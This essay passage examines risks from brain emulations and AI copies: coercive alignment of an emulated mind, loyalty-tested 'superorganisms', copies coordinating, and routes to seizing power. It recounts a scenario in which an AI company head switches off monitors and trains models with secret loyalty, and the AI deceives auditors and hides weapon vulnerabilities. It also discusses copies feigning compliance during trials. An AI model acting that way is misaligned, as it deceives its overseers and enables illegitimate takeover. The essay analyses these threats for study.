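Alexander thinks owners might not need to threaten emulations or copy docile people. If a boss controlled the part of an emulation's brain that produces feelings of reward, he could make her want nothing except to do her task, which Alexander considers worse than slavery. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive. Breaks help people work, letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems, and love and friendship help them build useful relationships. His reply is persuasive for engineering work but less so for clerical work. Owners would also first need to learn how to edit emulations' brains this precisely.

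### What it takes to make a mind obedient

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making a mind safe could wrong it. They imagine Emma, whom a company called OpenMind builds in the 2080s from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind comes to work much like a human's, though she is not a copy of any one person.

OpenMind gives Emma fake chances to escape, copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. It gets rid of unwanted thoughts by making her feel stress or fear whenever she has them, until she stops. Then it puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her new goals hold. This takes just under two calendar years, or about ten million years of her experience. The company then tests whether groups of her copies will conspire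 before it puts her on the market.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in the story. OpenMind creates Emma purely for use, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They argue that many of these wrongs are also safety measures. For example, to learn what Emma would do if she were free, the company has to deceive her into believing that she is. They don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten wrongs.

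Bradley and Saad think the company couldn't make it up to her with a pleasant life. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching that colleague in the nose. A later Emma's happiness also doesn't compensate the earlier versions the company deleted.

Another suggestion is to create a mind that wants to serve. Bradley and Saad reply that OpenMind can't write this wish directly into Emma. It has to train her to have it, and she can't consent to the training that makes her willing. This objection is weaker for the engineer, because she can agree before her scan and every copy will remember agreeing. She can even agree to tests that she won't recognise, as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug. But a copy may change her mind after a month of the work. If the company then restores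 her to the morning when she was still willing, her consent will mean very little, because the company can always get a willing worker this way.

Caplan sees no problem here because he doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious. He thinks they would feel no more pain than paper does in a shredder, and that a world of docile slaves would be "a great outcome" that left humans rich and safe. If he is right about consciousness, the workers would not be harmed, but he would need to be extremely confident that he is right. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, a company with ten thousand copied engineers would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of enslaving ten thousand people.

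### Would mistreatment lead to revolt?

Caplan expects more slavery among emulations than Hanson does, but he is less worried about revolt. He thinks most emulations will be slaves and sees no serious threat from them, because owners will have selected them for docility, as farmers have done with their animals. Hanson expects most of them to be free, or nearly so. Caplan (2016) reports that in a public debate that October, Hanson gave a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. In a comment below Caplan's account, Hanson said he had meant 30% at most.

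Mistreatment gives human-like workers a motive to disobey. Hanson notes in his review of slavery that working slaves to death led to more revolts. A copied engineer who remembers being free and finds that she can't leave has good reason to resent her owner. Her resentment would affect her behaviour whether or not she is conscious.

Selection would be less reliable than Caplan's comparison with farm animals suggests. Farmers bred docile cattle over many generations, and a cow can't pretend to be tame while it waits for a chance to escape. The owner of emulations would be choosing among existing people by watching what they do. Trials would remove anyone who resists openly, but not an engineer who hates her position, guesses that she is in a trial and waits. An owner who mistreats his workers and deletes all those who complain may be left with both contented workers and resentful ones who hide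 it, and he will find it hard to tell them apart.

Copies might also revolt at nearly the same time without communicating. On a plantation, treatment that drove one person to rebel might only make others miserable, but ten thousand copies of one engineer would have nearly the same breaking point. If overwork drives one of them to sabotage in her eleventh week, hundreds of others in the same job may reach that point within days.

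Frequent resets would prevent most of this, since a copy who is always returned to her first morning never accumulates weeks of memories. But some jobs need experience, and an owner can't reset the people who do them without losing what they know. Managers, server administrators and the engineers who train new copies would run for months or years. They would have the longest memories of how the owner treats people like them, the most time to plan and the most access to the machines. An owner worried about revolt would do best to treat those workers well, and to remember that they can see how he treats the rest.

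If an owner managed to remove all resistance, the copies would also obey instructions they should refuse. An engineer chosen because she never refuses an instruction will approve an unsafe bridge when the client insists, and so will all her copies. Armies and totalitarian governments would also have uses for workers who never refuse, and in Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind prepares special editions of Emma for them.

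## Could loyalty turn copies into a single power?

An owner who can't rely on fear or docility could instead copy somebody who cares more about the work than about surviving. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined where this might lead in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who will each accept deletion for the group's shared aims. In a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects and also applied the argument to other software workers.

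The members of a superorganism can be proud and argumentative. Ten thousand such engineers would count as one if each would rather stop existing than see the group's project fail.

### What a group gains from self-sacrifice

In Scott Alexander's example, a hospital replaces a tired surgeon with a rested copy. Shulman describes an employer that looks for the best moment of a worker's week. Suppose a company regularly saves an engineer's state and finds that she works fastest when started from her state at 11:10 on a Tuesday. For each short task, it starts a copy from that state and deletes her when she finishes. For a longer task, one copy first spends a week studying the site survey. The company then saves her state and starts fifty copies from it, each of whom does an hour of the design. Shulman thinks this approach could raise output from the same hardware severalfold on tasks that take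 less than an hour. A copy who cares mainly about herself would try to escape such a scheme.

That gain comes only once, but gains from training can accumulate. A company could teach a million copies of the engineer by slightly different methods, delete all but the one who learned most, and start the next round from her. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. If each round improved her work by only 2%, her output would double after 35 rounds. Some of the discoveries would work only on her mind, so competitors couldn't simply borrow them.

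A company that has spent heavily on such experiments must then stop others from copying the result. Labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than software does now, so pirates would have a strong motive to steal a better engineer. The engineer could also ruin the investment by copying herself freely, which would push her wage back to subsistence. Shulman points out that copies who all care about the group's income would limit their numbers without a court order, like a cartel whose members don't want to cheat. A stolen copy would also want the thief's business to fail.

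### How to make loyalty reliable

A company could use trial copies of the engineer to test her loyalty as well as how hard she can work. It would put the copies in staged situations, such as a generous offer from a rival, and watch the emulation software directly. If they passed, every worker would start from the same saved state. Experience changes people, so each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced her. Shulman thinks a company could produce any number of workers with the same stable motives this way.

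A few dozen trials might show how a copy usually behaves, but an army also has to worry about rare failures. If 300 copies face a temptation and none gives in, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a million copies on duty could still include up to a thousand traitors. The company can easily run more trials, but they only cover situations that somebody thought of staging.

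Resets also have drawbacks. The company has to update the template as laws, tools and clients change, and each update produces a slightly different person to test. Resets therefore stop individual copies from drifting, but not the template. A police officer who is reset every morning also has to learn about yesterday's case from notes, so anyone who can alter the notes can use her loyalty for their own purposes without changing her values.

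In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) calls what a group might achieve if its members had no self-interest "perfect co-operation". Sotala starts from the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why large groups find it hard to act together even when they agree on the goal. Suppose ten thousand copies of the engineer want to fund a campaign to change the law on deletion, and each $100 given brings $1,000 of benefit, spread evenly over all of them. A copy who gives $100 gets back ten cents. If all the copies are selfish, none gives anything, although each would gain $900 if they all gave $100. A copy who cares equally about every member gives the money because it counts the whole $1,000 as a benefit.

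Copying alone doesn't turn workers into a single power. Ten thousand copies of a selfish engineer have the same personality, but each cares about herself rather than the others. Sotala therefore says uploads might cooperate no better than people do now, and that much depends on how easily someone can modify their minds. A company that can't edit out selfishness has to find someone to copy who already has the right attitude.

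### Who would join, and how the groups would spread

Such people may not be rare. Some believe they survive as long as someone psychologically continuous with them does, a view the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman notes that the survey question is only about a person's successors. An engineer could expect to survive the machine and still object to being deleted and replaced by a sister copy.

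Patriotism or devotion to a cause could have the same effect, even if the copies held no particular theory of identity. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, if other copies remained to continue her life's projects. Someone who judges actions only by their results might agree to give up her place to a copy who would do more good.

Even an engineer who cares only about her own future could end up founding a superorganism. Suppose she is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both. She doesn't want either to rob the other, so she has a reason, before the split, to make them care about each other. If she has ways to strengthen such feelings, she will want to use them on her descendants, who may then be far less selfish than she is.

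At subsistence wages, being 3% less productive would be enough to put a copy out of work, so the severalfold advantage of superorganisms would be overwhelming. Shulman concludes that they could come to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. A government could ban them, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. The neighbours would then have to drop their bans or risk conquest. This part of Shulman's argument depends on Hanson's growth rates, which are probably too high. Slower growth would give governments years to negotiate a common rule.

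### A war that only one side can afford

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack by either would destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. If the inhabitants care about their own survival, an attack would be a disaster, because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism, however, deletes and replaces its members every day. After the retaliation, it could build new computers, partly with resources taken from the enemy, and fill them with copies from its saved files.

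A superorganism would have to double its numbers a little more than three times to recover. That would take just over three months at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, and less than three and a half years at one doubling a year. Deterrence works by threatening losses that the other side can't bear, and a superorganism might be able to bear these losses.

Opponents could still respond by targeting the saved files instead of the running copies, since a superorganism that lost every file could not recover. The attacker would also have to be very sure that its losses would stop at 90%. If there were a one-in-ten chance that retaliation would destroy everything, members who cared only about the group's aims would have more reason than anyone to hesitate. The danger also depends on what those aims are. Copies of a patriotic soldier are fighting for her compatriots, and if those compatriots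 are biological people, saved files could not restore them. The danger is greatest when the copies value only their own lineage, or a cause that a tenth of them could carry on.

### An army made from one mind

A ruler today needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. Shulman argues that copies of a single saved state could staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy, and be reset to prevent any change of opinion. There might even be enough copies for one to watch each of the other residents. He thinks the result could be an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

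Such a power could be permanent because it would prevent the usual way out, which is for someone who dislikes the system to end up leading it. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman says that the Soviet Union collapsed because Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of a system he thought was terrible in many ways, and then wouldn't use violence to hold it together. A government that filled its senior posts with copies of a mind tested for loyalty would not promote someone like him by accident.

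The same staff could defend a liberal constitution just as stubbornly. If the template believed in free elections, a million police officers copied from it would refuse to help a president cancel one. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that automated forces should reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and should also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a version without emulations, in which decision-makers give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and reload the original to check later versions against it.

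Such a check can find departures from the original but not mistakes in it. Incorruptible officers sworn to the American constitution of 1789 would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. A constitution with incorruptible enforcers needs a good amendment procedure, and the enforcers need to be as loyal to that procedure as to the text.

Shulman also describes how two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty, such as a ban on a dangerous technology. Each state's government consists of copies from its own superorganism. Normally neither would admit the other's inspectors, who might be spies. Shulman proposes joint teams with members from both superorganisms. Each team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering and whose code both states can read. All members see the same information, and each can raise the alarm independently. They can send out only short public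 messages, which leaves little room for hidden ones. The states regularly restore the inspectors from an earlier saved version, so the team can go anywhere without carrying secrets home.

The design is clever, but inspectors who forget everything will not notice a pattern that takes months to appear. Some record has to outlast the inspectors, and both states would have to trust whoever keeps it.

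If enough superorganisms joined such an arrangement, they would form a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single global decision-making power that no rival can challenge. Shulman expects them to want one because, without it, competition would push each lineage to try risky alterations to its members' minds, and a group that refused might fall below subsistence. Colonists racing one another through space might also use nearly all the resources they found to go faster. A singleton could prevent both, but it would also fix in place the values of whoever formed it. Shulman therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations with great care, before competition has changed them.

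### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in an October 2011 Overcoming Bias post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that groups can gain enormously from coordination, especially in war, but doubts that they need shared values to coordinate or that shared values come with few drawbacks.

He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that an engineer could install unchanged in every part of a large system. In real minds, values may be mixed up with everything else. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. He sees the same pattern in biology and human organisations, where values agree closely within one brain, fairly closely within a team or firm, and much less across a species or nation.

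Starting every worker from one template avoids those differences, but Hanson thinks it would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy of the engineer spends a year on bridges and another spends a year on tunnels, there may be no known way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single template who is fairly good at both will lose work to specialists in each. Shulman's method allows the company to save both a bridge template and a tunnel template, but then it has two people to test for loyalty. With a thousand specialities it would have a thousand people to test, each of whom would keep learning.

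Hanson also thinks selecting harder for loyalty would damage other traits. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he doubts there are easy improvements left. Moving a mind closer to the ideal team member might make it less agile. This argument is plausible for editing minds but weaker for selecting among them, since an employer needs only one brilliant engineer who is also devoted.

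Hanson's most important objection is that property, contracts and trade can supply most of the gains. Before an engineer makes a copy of herself, she can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He compares this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and extending those rights to dealings within a lineage would take little extra effort.

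For ordinary work he is probably right. A company that owns the server can delete an engineer at the end of the day whether or not she is loyal. But contracts depend on people to enforce them. Landlords could evict starving farmers because the soldiers and bailiffs were not starving themselves. In an economy of copies, the guards and server administrators might also be living at subsistence and facing deletion at the end of a shift, and they would be in a position to resist. Employers would pay most for loyalty in those jobs. Shulman's case is also strongest there, since he is concerned partly with political action and other matters that no court can settle.

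### Does being the same help copies to coordinate?

Hanson remarks that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". For example, two copies of the engineer may both want someone to call the client, and each may assume the other has done it. Copies of AI models offer a rough way to study this problem, although nobody knows how closely emulations would resemble them.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran around 53,000 games with thirteen language models for *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. In each game, copies of one model each chose an action, without communicating and with no earlier rounds to learn from. The researchers told each copy only that the other players were running the same model, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. They scored the results against a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A score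 of 0 matched the equilibrium, 1 was the best joint result and −1 was the worst.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven types of two-player game. In some of them, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by betraying her partner, whatever the partner does. But a copy can reason that an identical mind will make the same choice, so either both will cooperate or both will betray. If human copies reasoned this way soon after being copied, they could cooperate without caring about one another, though the reasoning would weaken as their experiences diverged.

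Sameness hurt the copies when they had to choose differently. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in those games because both copies tended to pick the same action. In teams with three possible actions, almost all the small models fell below the benchmark. The researchers didn't test the two strongest models in teams, but those models had been much better at choosing differently, so greater ability may solve part of the problem. Copies at work could also talk to each other or follow a rule, such as having the copy with the lowest serial number phone the client.

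*CooperBench* (2026) found that two coding agents who could communicate did worse at a pair of programming tasks than one agent doing both. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell steadily as the number of agents rose from two to four. Agents have improved a great deal since this January 2026 study, so it is better evidence that coordination is a separate skill than that copies will always lack it.

Copies in a superorganism would also share weaknesses. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models work out what others think, and found that copies of one model made the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. The part of this effect specific to each model was stronger in more accurate models. This suggests that in an army made from one mind, a lie that deceives one guard may deceive all of them. An enemy who captured a single copy could try many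 lies on her, resetting her after each one, and then use the most effective lie on the others.

### How large would the loyal group be?

The evidence favours Hanson on the final step of the argument. Shared values are one of several things that help groups coordinate, a single template is costly to maintain, and Shulman's mechanism does not force rival lineages to merge into a world power. They might merge by treaty, but that would be a political choice, and they could fail to agree, as human governments often have.

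Hanson says that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might operate "at a somewhat larger scale" than today's. In an added note, Hanson accepts that employers would fill some occupations entirely with copies of one intensely trained worker, and that those copies would coordinate a bit more easily. But a family of a billion copies that ran most of the world's data centres would have enormous power, even if it made up only a thousandth of all emulations.

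In *The Age of Em* five years later, Hanson moved closer to Shulman's view. He calls all the copies of one original a clan, and expects clan members to trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do now. Clans would borrow, bargain and take legal responsibility as units. He expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than family favouritism is today, and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, partly because they could fill positions of trust with short-lived copies.

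Other loyalties would compete with loyalty to the clan. Hanson expects most emulations to put their energy into identifying with their job and team, and to avoid social settings that include another member of their clan. An engineer who spends every day with the same colleagues from other clans may come to care more about them than about a billion copies of herself she has never met. Resets would prevent that, but they would also prevent the friendships and shared experience that make long-standing teams good at their work.

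The most likely superorganism is therefore a workforce that serves one firm, government or ruler, and it could do great damage even at that size. A company might use one to hide fraud, and a dictator might use one to stay in power for centuries. Neither has to control the world or perfect the method, because they need loyal copies only in the few jobs where a refusal would stop them.

A dictator who relied on copies of one devoted officer would still depend on her opinion of him. If he ordered a massacre she couldn't forgive, he might lose the loyalty of every copy within hours. He could restart them from a file saved before the massacre, but that would work only as long as nobody told them what had happened.

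## How could ambition lead to a seizure of power?

Someone trying to seize power has to get past police, courts, rivals and colleagues with a conscience, and copying could weaken each of these obstacles. The ambitious person might be a digital worker who takes power together with copies of herself, or an owner, manager or politician who takes power using digital workers who have no wish to rule.

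### Having human desires is not enough

An emulation with human values could still be dangerous, because humans want security and admiration for themselves. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that human values would make an emulation safe "flat out, dangerously false". AI safety researchers call an agent aligned with people if it wants what is good for them, and someone can want good things for herself without wanting them for others. Dearnaley says that wanting them for others is unusual enough among humans to have a special name, love. He cites the invention of locks and the police as evidence that people are not aligned with one another.

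He grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, apart from a few percent who are psychopaths. But he thinks societies also need law to keep order, and they know how to enforce it only against people of ordinary ability. A human burglar has one pair of hands and has to sleep, and the police can outnumber him. A copy could run at ten times human speed, restore herself from a backup and call on thousands of others like her, who would still be free if the police arrested her.

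Dearnaley also imagines uploads racing to upgrade their own intelligence until the winner controls everything. This is more speculative, since copying the engineer doesn't make her more intelligent. But his argument doesn't depend on these upgrades, because uploads are software and so can be copied many times and run at high speed.

His standard for alignment is very high. A well-aligned agent, as he describes it, has no self-interested desires and is closer to an angel than to a good person. No society has had such members, yet many have avoided dictatorship because enough people followed the rules and could enforce them against the others. Emulations would be no better than the people they came from, so the important question is whether anyone could still enforce rules against them.

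Dearnaley doubts that a virtual palace and virtual servants would satisfy an ambitious upload. Dictators also want to make other people behave as they think right, and they rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people want power for its own sake. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game in which a substantial fraction of participants accepted less money in exchange for deciding what others received, although the power brought them no other benefit.

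### What power does to ordinary people

Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them, or because people who behave badly are keener to get power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, separated the two explanations by assigning power at random. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided how much real money they and their one or three anonymous followers in the same room would get.

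By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to benefit the followers, or gain 50 points by making the followers lose a total of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 points by making the followers lose a total of 180. In both selfish options, a sixth of the points the followers lost went to nobody.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) ran the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish option. The first results column comes from a statistical model of the choices, and the second is a simple count.

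| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. In the second, having more followers lowered leaders' scores on a test of principled moral reasoning, which they took after learning their role and before dividing the money. The test may have kept them from acting more selfishly by making them think harder about fairness. The effect of extra options is also somewhat uncertain, since it lost statistical significance when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

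The design also allows other explanations. The fourth option paid three times as much as the third, so leaders who had it faced a bigger temptation as well as a wider choice. And because the total loss stayed the same, each of three followers lost only 20 points, while a single follower would have lost 60. Leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people. An owner of a million copies would have both an enormous prize to gain and victims who each lose a small part of it.

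A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders over fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed a selfish option. The researchers then gave some leaders two more followers and, later, the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had not endorsed a selfish option, 81% of those given more power chose one at least once in the later rounds, compared with 53% of the others. Leaders who scored high on honesty started out less selfish, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. If hormones cause part of this effect, an emulation's owner might be able to adjust them in software.

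The results of larger reviews are more mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that briefly making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others, though the result depended partly on whether anybody could see what they did. Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University led *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies, which found that power affects behaviour mainly by changing how people feel. *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that power amplifies whatever traits leaders already have.

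If that is right, the average effect of power matters less for copied workers than the character of the few people whom employers copy. Power might make one engineer more generous and another more ruthless, and all of each engineer's copies would then change in the same way. The experiments also tested something much milder than a takeover, since leaders chose an option from a list that the researchers had given them. A copy who tried to seize a data centre would break the law and risk deletion.

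### One ambitious mind, many times over

An engineer who wants to run her company can plot only in her spare time, and she has to recruit anyone who helps her. Suppose a digital copy of her gets hold of hardware that can run 100,000 copies at ten times human speed. Together they would do a million person-years of work a year, or about 2,700 a day. They could finish a project that would take a thousand engineers five years in less than two days, if they could divide the work perfectly.

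Using many copies of a digital mind would not speed up every part of a seizure of power, because some steps have to wait for others. A step that takes one person a month would still take three days for copies working ten times as fast. Building a factory or winning an election would speed up much less, since both depend on events outside the computer. The copies would have the greatest advantage in work done entirely online, such as breaking into other computers, trading and writing persuasive messages.

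Copying also makes it less likely that a plot will be betrayed, which is how many conspiracies fail. If a plotter needs ten colleagues and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping her secret, there is only an 11% chance that none of them reports her. A copy can predict fairly well how ten others started from the same file that morning will respond, based on how she would respond herself.

But ambition doesn't unite copies as loyalty does. All 100,000 want to run the company, and only one can. Dearnaley stresses that uploads would not be aligned with each other either, and he expects a race for power to go badly for most of them as well as for biological people. The copies could agree before they split to draw lots for the top job, but the losers would have to keep the bargain, perhaps for years, while remembering that they had once been exactly as ambitious as the winner. They would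 be more likely to keep cooperating if the plot was quick, or if they cared more about the group's success than their own, as in a superorganism.

The hardware is a more immediate problem. On Carlsmith's estimate, the copies in this example would need about a tenth of the AI computing capacity the world had in 2025, and nobody could steal that much without being noticed. But the survey of expert forecasts suggested there may be enough computing power for a trillion digital minds by the time the first one exists. In that case, the copies would need only about a millionth of it.

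### Could copies steal the computers they need?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the danger to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal.

Low wages would make stealing hardware extremely profitable. Suppose a copy costs $100 a week to run and earns $102. On rented hardware, she saves $2 a week and needs fifty weeks to pay for one week of a second copy. On stolen hardware, she keeps all $102 and can pay for the second copy immediately. A family of copies that stole its hardware could therefore outgrow every honest family without being any better at its work. It could also use the extra copies to look for weaknesses in more computers, making further thefts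 easier. If hardware were secure, the family would have to pay for every new copy out of its earnings, while competing with equally good workers.

Governments would be in a similar position. If two countries could break into each other's data centres and fill them with copies of their own analysts and soldiers, each would have a reason to attack first. Good security would remove much of that incentive, because neither side could gain a workforce overnight.

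Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Publishing the technology would help if computers can be kept secure, but might be more dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reasons to expect that computers can be kept secure, so they tentatively recommend open research and free software.

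Computing power is already less of an obstacle than scanning and modelling a brain, so the chance to build emulations while computers were slow has largely passed. The first human emulation will probably arrive when there is plenty of hardware ready to run copies of it. This is more dangerous than if emulation had come early, and it makes securing that hardware more important.

### Rulers who no longer need people

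In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Gorbachev's reforms detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. People who seize power depend on others to fire the guns, collect the taxes and run the power stations, and a few refusals in the right places can be enough to stop them. Shulman warned that a ruler whose staff were all copies of one tested mind would be much less likely to face such scattered refusals.

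Rulers have also needed their subjects' work, so a general strike can bring down a government. If copies did most of the work and most tax revenue came from data centres, the government could survive a strike by the whole human population, and would have less reason to keep people content.

Forethought, a research organisation, examined this problem for AI in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode, Forethought's Tom Davidson discusses three ways in which AI could help a few people seize power, with an estimated likelihood of about 10% over the next 30 years. With emulations, they might look like this:

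- Singular loyalty: an army replaces its soldiers with copies who openly obey the head of state and nobody else.
- Secret loyalty: a company hires out copies to banks and ministries, where they do good work but put the company's head first when it matters.
- Exclusive access: a politician has a million fast copies of the best strategist, while her opponents can hire only a few.

Secret loyalty would be the hardest of these to achieve with human-like workers, because the copies would have to deceive colleagues they may come to like, and any one copy could confess. Open loyalty requires no deception, and a parliament might approve an army of copies because they are cheap and spare human lives, without paying enough attention to whose orders they will follow.

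### A company head takes over quietly

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario about AI workers with secret loyalties. In July 2027, the head of OpenBrain, a fictional company, expects the government to take control of the company's AI soon. He wants to keep the government out, both because he wants a good future for humanity and because he likes being in charge.

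He doesn't dare ask his engineers to corrupt the company's AI, so he consults an unmonitored version that never refuses a request. He learns that a team of its copies could do the job if somebody switched off certain monitors. He already has wide access to the company's systems, and he gets the rest of the access he needs from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies. The copies then train the next model to serve him in secret, and that model passes the loyalty on to its successor.

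In one scenario, an oversight committee is set up a few months too late. The AI helps persuade the government to hand over rival companies' computers, deceives the rivals' auditors and hides weaknesses in the code of military weapons. The head of OpenBrain could stage a coup but doesn't need to, because he fills the president's staff with people loyal to him and makes the real decisions behind the scenes. Meanwhile, the AI promotes him on social media.

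Members of AI Futures Project put the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. They would give a higher figure if it included small groups. These are guesses. The scenario requires that developers can give AI the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, that one company is far ahead, and that its head is willing to seize power. They acknowledge a tension between the first two conditions, since a company that can't check its AI's goals will find it hard to know whether it has instilled the right ones. They also think a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a plot.

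The company head would have to ask emulated engineers for help, and because they have consciences, one might go to the police. But he could ask a copy, delete her if she refused, and try another argument on a fresh copy who remembered nothing. If each argument independently had a 2% chance of working, a hundred attempts would give him an 87% chance of success. This overstates his chances, because someone who refuses on principle will probably refuse every time. Still, he would lose only a few minutes when a copy refused, rather than risk prison by asking a human colleague.

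Even then, he would rely on workers who may have ambitions of their own. The Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors, murdered several of them and in AD 193 sold the throne to the highest bidder. Copies who ran a dictator's weapons and surveillance would be in at least as strong a position. AI Futures Project similarly points out that an AI could exploit the company head and later turn on him. Until it did, the plot would look the same from outside whether the AI was loyal or not, so he couldn't be sure which kind he had. This risk might deter a cautious person, though probably not one who is confident of his own judgment.

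### Who would stop them?

Rivals are the most obvious check on a takeover. AI Futures Project expects a takeover to be harder if several teams stay close together, and competing owners would have good reason to watch one another. Rivals offer less protection when workforces grow faster. A company with a three-month lead has eight times as many workers as its nearest rival if workforces double every month, but only 19% more if they double every year, which also gives rivals longer to respond. But in the scenario, OpenBrain keeps a lead of three to six months and then uses the government to eliminate its American competitors in the name of national security. A real government might do the same even if nobody were plotting a takeover.

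Most people never try to seize power, which is some reason for hope, though few have had a realistic chance. Even in the most tempting version of the first leadership experiment, about a fifth of the leaders took nothing extra. But Mineault and colleagues include aggression and power-seeking among the motives that an emulation might inherit, and even a small number of people with strong motives of this kind could be dangerous. If 2% of a thousand originals would take power given a safe opportunity, those twenty people would have perhaps twenty billion copies between them. The other 980 originals would have far more copies, and most of those would have strong reason to resist because they would lose from a takeover. They could do so only if they noticed in time and controlled enough of the hardware.

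Employers might also avoid copying anyone dangerous. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggests that owners could power down troublemakers or copy them less often. Dearnaley thinks sabotage becomes more effective as technology grows more complex, so an advanced society can't safely have even a few skilled people who are deeply unhappy with their position. Selecting for docility would probably make such people rarer, even if some hid their feelings.

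Docility would also help an owner who wanted power for himself. Employees gave the head of OpenBrain his access because they were too submissive to question his story about spies. A docile engineer who would never plot against her company might well switch off its monitors the first time its head asked.

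## How could well-meaning workers cause harm together?

The engineer who switches off the monitors for her boss does not want power, and she may finish her shift believing that she helped catch a spy. People who take part in serious harm often have a story like this about what they are doing. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2002) explains how they come to believe it through "moral disengagement", the ways people set aside their own moral standards so that harmful acts feel acceptable.

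In Bandura's account, people mostly behave decently because they expect to think badly of themselves if they don't. That expectation restrains them only when they see an act as wrong and as their own doing. Someone who describes the act to herself differently can keep all her principles and still do harm. Bandura cites a finding that teenagers who differ widely in delinquency don't differ in abstract moral values.

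### Eight excuses for one cracked bridge

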